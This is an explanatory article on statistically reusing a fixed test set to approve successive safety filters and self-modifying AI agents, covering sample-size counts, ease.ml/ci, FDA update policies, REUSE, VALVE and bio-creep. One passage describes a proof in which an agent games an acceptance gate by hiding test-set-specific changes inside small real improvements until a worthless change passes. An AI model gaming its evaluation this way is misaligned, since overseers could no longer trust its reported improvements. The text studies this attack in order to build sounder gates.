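If the developer may study anything except the approval set, the set can influence the next filter only through the decision history, the sequence of approvals and rejections so far. Before drawing the set, one could therefore list the filter that the developer would submit after each possible history, as in the counting argument described earlier. If the developer makes random choices, those can be fixed in advance too. Because the list doesn't depend on the set, the formula for a single honest test applies to each filter on it.

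With three rounds, the list has seven filters: one for the first round, two for the second and four for the third. The developer will submit only three, but nobody knows beforehand which three. If the gate would reject every over-blocking filter on the list, it can't wrongly approve one, whichever three the developer submits. With T rounds, the list has 2^T − 1 filters.

Now take a gate that allows no blocks, a limit of 0.1% on the true false-positive rate, a total risk of 5% and 100 rounds. By the sample-size formula for N filters fixed in advance, the gate needs ln(N / 0.05) / 0.001 requests. The size of N depends on when the developer replaces the set:

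- At the first approval. Testing on the same set continues only after an unbroken run of rejections, so there is one possible filter per round and N = 100. The logarithm is 7.60, which gives about 7,600 requests.
- At the fifth approval. A filter on the list can follow any history with at most four approvals. Each such filter corresponds to a choice of one to five rounds out of 100, namely the rounds of the earlier approvals and the round in which the developer submits it. So N = C(100, 1) + C(100, 2) + … + C(100, 5) = 79,375,495. The logarithm is 21.19, which gives about 21,200 requests.
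- Never. Any pattern of approvals and rejections can occur, so N = 2^100 − 1, or about 1.27 × 10^30. The logarithm is 72.31, which gives about 72,300 requests.

Even the last figure is less than a tenth of the 760,000 requests needed to use a new set in every round. In the first case, the developer adapts to every rejection but needs no more requests than for 100 filters written in advance, because anyone still testing on the set could have assumed that the earlier filters were rejected.

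The length of the list depends mostly on the number of approvals. If the developer replaces the set at the fifth approval, allowing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 raises the requirement only from 21,200 benign requests to about 32,700. With no limit on approvals, 1,000 rounds would require about 696,000.

### The same count in software testing

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for software teams that has this count built in. Continuous integration means testing every change to a program automatically as developers submit it. With this tool, one team supplies the test set and a condition for passing, such as that the new model must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one. Another team submits models and learns whether they passed. The tool calculates how many labelled examples the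 test set needs, and raises an alarm when the set reaches its planned number of uses. The developers may then read the old set and use it for further development.

The first team chooses one of three modes. If developers see every result, the tool covers all 2^H histories of H rounds. If the first pass triggers a request for a new set, it covers only H histories. In the third mode, the tool accepts every change and sends the results to someone outside the development team, so it also covers only H histories. That mode would suit a team that wants to monitor its filters, but it can't be used to approve them, because users would also get the filters that failed.

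For 32 rounds at 99.99% reliability, with developers seeing every result, the tool requires 6,279 examples to measure accuracy within five percentage points and about 157,000 to measure it within one. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical for 32 rounds because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label.

By the same formula, a margin of 0.1 percentage points would take about 15.7 million examples. A benign gate that allows no blocks needs about 31,400 for the same number of rounds and the same reliability. It needs fewer because it only has to show that the filter blocks less than 0.1% of benign requests, while the general formula has to work for error rates near 50%.

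Renggli and colleagues also save labour by labelling only the examples on which the old and new models disagree. Successive versions of a filter disagree on very few requests, so reviewers comparing two versions on live traffic would have little to label.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a related rule for systems trained in simulation. If a candidate fails the test, the method tries the next one on the same data and collects more data only if that one also fails. It fixes the error levels for the whole series at the start, because its guarantee doesn't hold if they depend on the data. A filter team should likewise set the number of rounds, the permitted approvals and the limit on blocks before the first test.

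### Strict gates reject good filters

A gate that allows no blocked requests already rejects many good filters in a single test, and it rejects more of them with the larger sets needed here. A filter that blocks 0.02% of benign requests, a fifth of the limit, passes 22% of the time with 7,600 requests and 1.4% of the time with 21,200. With 72,300 it passes about once in two million tries, so the gate would avoid wrong approvals mainly because it would approve almost nothing.

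The developer can fix this with a larger set and a gate that tolerates some blocks. For example, if the gate allows up to 16 blocks in 55,000 requests, a filter with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 6 in 10 billion chance of passing. Multiplying that chance by the 79 million filters on the list for five approvals gives just under 5%. The filter with a true rate of 0.02% would block about 11 of the 55,000 requests on average and pass 94% of the time.

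| When the developer replaces the set | Requests if the gate allows no blocks | Chance that a 0.02% filter passes | A more tolerant gate with the same guarantee | Chance that a 0.02% filter passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first approval | 7,600 | 22% | 6 blocks in 19,100 | 91% |
| At the fifth approval | 21,200 | 1.4% | 16 blocks in 55,000 | 94% |
| After 100 rounds, with any pattern | 72,300 | about 1 in 2 million | 42 blocks in 171,000 | 92% |

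Using a new set for every round would take 19,100 requests per round, or 1.9 million over 100 rounds, to provide the same protection and give good filters the same chance of passing. One reused set of 171,000 requests therefore replaces 11 times as many new ones, provided that the gate returns only pass or fail.

Filters whose true rate is slightly below 0.1% will still almost always fail. A filter with a true rate of 0.05% would block about 27 of the 55,000 requests on average, so it would pass the gate less than 2% of the time. A team that wants to approve such filters needs a larger set or a looser limit.

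### What extra feedback costs

Adding even a little detail to the verdict lengthens the list quickly. If a reviewer mentions whether a rejected filter came close to passing, each round has three possible answers instead of two. For 100 rounds, with any pattern of answers allowed and no benign requests blocked, the number of requests needed rises from 72,300 to about 112,000.

Showing the developer blocked requests costs far more. Suppose the gate releases five requests after every failure and no longer counts them in later tests. The next filter can now depend on the text of those five, but for any particular choice of five, the remaining requests are still untouched. The list therefore has to cover every possible choice of five requests from n, in each of the 99 rounds before the last. The condition becomes roughly

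0.001 × n ≥ 99 × ln C(n, 5) + ln(1 / 0.05)

and the smallest n that satisfies it is about 7.4 million. That is almost ten times what new sets for all 100 rounds would take, so reusing the set no longer saves anything.

Even if the gate shows only five requests, once, in a round chosen beforehand, the requirement rises from 72,300 to about 126,000. Showing those five requests uses up as much of the guarantee as 78 rounds of returning only pass or fail.

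Automated systems often return more than pass or fail. Wang and colleagues give their optimiser a list of changed outcomes each round. With 50 validation tasks, that list can carry up to 79 bits, so they report final results on separate test tasks.

### Dividing the risk unequally

Giving every filter on the list an equal share of the 5% risk, as we have so far, is wasteful when some histories are much more likely than others. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies updates to medical software with the same one-bit feedback and the same list of 2^T − 1 candidates. In its method, the developer gives larger shares to the histories they expect. When the gate approves a candidate, its share passes to the tests that follow, which makes later good updates easier to approve.

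The researchers, several of them from the FDA, also developed versions that account for how similar successive updates are. In their experiments, these methods kept wrong approvals under control and approved many more good updates than equal shares did. Successive filters are usually near-copies, so these methods could help a filter gate a lot.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies unequal shares to AI agents that modify themselves. Its method, REUSE, decides which modifications to keep by testing them repeatedly on one fixed set of tasks. The two main assumptions are that the test set is a random sample, independent of everything that shaped the search at the start, and that it influences later candidates only through REUSE's decisions. If both hold, then with a chosen probability, such as 95%, every modification REUSE accepts in the whole run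 is a real improvement over the version it replaces.

The test compares the two versions on the same tasks and ignores those where they agree. Let M be the number of tasks where they differ, and n₊ the number of these where only the new version succeeds. If the new version were no better, each difference would favour it with probability at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. For a filter on a benign set, n₊ is the number of requests that the old version blocked and the new one allows.

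REUSE has to compare this p-value with a very small number, since it covers all the histories. At round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, each comparison receives a share of the total risk α equal to

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

The first two factors keep the total below α however long the run lasts. C(t − 1, p) counts the possible sets of rounds in which the earlier acceptances happened, and the powers of K account for the choice among candidates in the current round and those earlier ones. Half the share goes to the coin-toss test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. The method records this bound but doesn't show it to the agent.

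Suppose a filter team uses REUSE with α = 5% and one candidate per round. In the first round, a new filter that causes no new blocks has to unblock at least eight approval requests to pass. In round 20, after three acceptances, it has to unblock at least 29. A current filter that blocks 0.1% of 10,000 requests blocks only ten, so no revision could pass in round 20. The set would need to contain several times as many blocked requests.

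Sun and colleagues prove that part of this growing strictness is unavoidable for a broad class of similar tests. Their proof constructs an agent that sees only whether each change is accepted. The agent collects changes that happen to suit the test set, each hidden inside a small real improvement, and then submits a worthless combination of them. If the required evidence grows only in proportion to the number of accepted changes, the agent will almost certainly get a worthless change accepted on a large enough test set. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't settle whether the result holds for pass-or-fail items such as blocked requests.

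### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a small prediction program. The researchers compared different rules for choosing which change to accept, using the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples in every round. They repeated each run with 30 random seeds and measured the effect of every accepted change on 50,000 other examples. They called an acceptance false if the change brought no improvement there.

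The table shows five of the eight rules. The totals of accepted changes are approximate, because the paper gives averages per run.

| Rule | False acceptances with 2,000 examples | False acceptances with 10,000 examples | Final gain in accuracy, in percentage points (2,000 / 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best of the eight if it beats the current version | 75 of 390 | 71 of 426 | 7.04 / 7.19 |
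| Search from a pool of the best versions | 89 of 429 | 59 of 411 | 6.72 / 6.85 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 of 192 | 3 of 243 | 6.45 / 7.23 |
| Divide 5% equally among all 1,600 candidates | 0 of 39 | 0 of 195 | 2.35 / 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 96 | 0 of 177 | 7.02 / 7.19 |

The share of false acceptances peaked at 20.7% in the search from a pool with 2,000 examples. REUSE had no false acceptances and accepted far fewer changes than the rules without error control, but it reached nearly the same accuracy as the best of them. With 2,000 examples, the reused set overstated the final gain by 0.43 points under the first rule and by 0.05 under REUSE.

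Dividing the risk equally also produced no false acceptances, even though it doesn't account for adaptation, so the experiment doesn't show that covering every history was necessary here. The large difference in accuracy between these two rules with 2,000 examples also has more than one possible cause. Only REUSE first screened drafts on 20,000 development examples, and its language model never saw scores from the reused set.

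The rule that tests each candidate at the 5% level is a simplified stand-in for *PACE* (2026), another method for self-modifying agents. *PACE* criticises fixed corrections because they require knowing the number of tests in advance and use up the permitted error so quickly that they miss real gains. It proposes a sequential test meant to stay valid however many times the developer looks at the data. Sun and colleagues reply that such guarantees still require candidates chosen independently of the test data.

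REUSE tests whether a revision improves a filter, while an approval gate tests whether the filter meets a fixed limit. REUSE should accept a revision that lowers the false-positive rate from 2% to 1.5%, but that revision would fail a limit of 0.5%. A filter gate could use both tests on the same set, splitting the 5% risk between them. It would still have to check detection separately, because REUSE tracks only one score.

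### Limiting the number of accepted changes

A gate can keep the list short by accepting only clear improvements. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to programming agents that write notes for themselves while they work. Its system, VALVE, adds new notes to an agent's memory only if they raise the agent's success rate by at least two percentage points on a fixed panel of 50 tasks. Because the success rate can't exceed 100%, an agent that starts at 60% can have at most 20 updates accepted, however many it proposes.

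The agent's memory changes only when the gate accepts an update, so in a run of at most T tests, the k-th accepted update corresponds to one of C(T, k) choices of k rounds. The same counts appear in the sum for five approvals above. Li and colleagues allow the k-th acceptance a risk of δ / (k(k + 1)), where δ is the total risk, and derive a limit on how much harm an accepted update can do on new tasks.

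The researchers tested the system on four software projects with three language models, for 12 runs of about 1,000 tasks each. Without the gate, agents ended on average 0.9 points above their starting success rate, after falling 6.1 points from their peak. With the gate, they ended 14.9 points above it and fell only 1.5 points from the peak. These results were measured on 100 tasks that the gate never used. The gated agents kept 396 notes in total, compared with 4,446 without the gate.

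The guarantee for individual updates was much weaker than these results. According to the paper's calculation, a panel needs 136 tasks to ensure that none of up to seven accepted updates lowers the success rate on new tasks by more than ten points, but this panel had 50. The calculation also assumes at most 60 tests, and at least one run used 85. The gains measured on the separate evaluation tasks are good evidence that the gate helped, but the reused panel could not have established them.

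Filter developers can use the same method by requiring each new filter to catch at least one percentage point more of the harmful requests than the last approved one. If the first approved filter catches 90%, there can be at most 11 approvals. If a filter must block none of the benign requests to pass, 100 rounds then require a benign set of about 35,700 requests instead of 72,300. The gate should also check detection first, so that candidates that fail there never reach the benign set and don't count towards the 100 rounds.

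### Gradual decline through approved changes

Quality can fall even if the gate makes no statistical errors. If each new version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, many small declines can add up to a large one. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the previous one.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the FDA proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under rules agreed in advance. They simulated a diagnostic program and judged it by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). For a safety filter, these correspond to the detection rate and the share of benign requests allowed. An update was acceptable if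 it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five percentage points.

In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but two consecutive updates together lowered both measures. When the gate compared each update only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. When it compared each update with every version approved so far, both stayed near 78%.

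Comparing updates with the original version alone is not enough either. In a second simulation, the updates first improved the program and then alternately worsened and improved it. A gate that compared updates only with the weak original accepted many of the bad ones, and both measures ended at about 75%. When the gate compared updates with all approved versions, both ended at about 80%.

The gate can make the extra comparisons without dividing the permitted error among them. It tests the new version against the oldest approved one first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. To be wrongly approved, a version must pass the first comparison it should fail, so each test can use the full error level for that update. However, the stricter policies approved large improvements more slowly in another simulation, where every proposal was much better than the last.

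Feng and colleagues tested updates on newly collected patient data, so overfitting did not cause this decline. A filter team could see the same decline even if it drew new benign requests for every round. Suppose a gate approves any new filter that catches more harmful requests than the current one and has a false-positive rate no more than 0.05 percentage points higher. Ten approvals could then raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.6%. With ten million benign requests a day, daily wrong blocks would rise from 10,000 to 60,000.

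A fixed limit of 0.5% would stop this drift, but only after the rate had risen fivefold. The gate can prevent most of the rise by also requiring each filter's rate to stay within 0.05 percentage points of the lowest rate among the approved filters. If the gate reports only the overall decision, this condition gives the developer no extra feedback, but the team has to count possible errors in the comparison toward the 5% risk.

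*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) extends this kind of protection to an unlimited series of updates. It divides a fixed total risk among successive audits, giving the k-th audit a share proportional to 1/k², so the number of labels an audit needs grows only with the logarithm of k. It guarantees that no audit will approve an update that is worse than the current version by more than the stated tolerance. Losses within the tolerance can still add up over many updates, so a filter gate would also need a fixed limit.

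All these guarantees apply to the population that the test data came from. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier protections against bio-creep hold only if that population stays the same, and develops approval policies for populations that change. A benign set can remain statistically valid for 100 rounds while users start asking about new subjects, but its results will then be accurate only for the old traffic. The developer should therefore give each set an expiry date as well as a maximum number of approvals.
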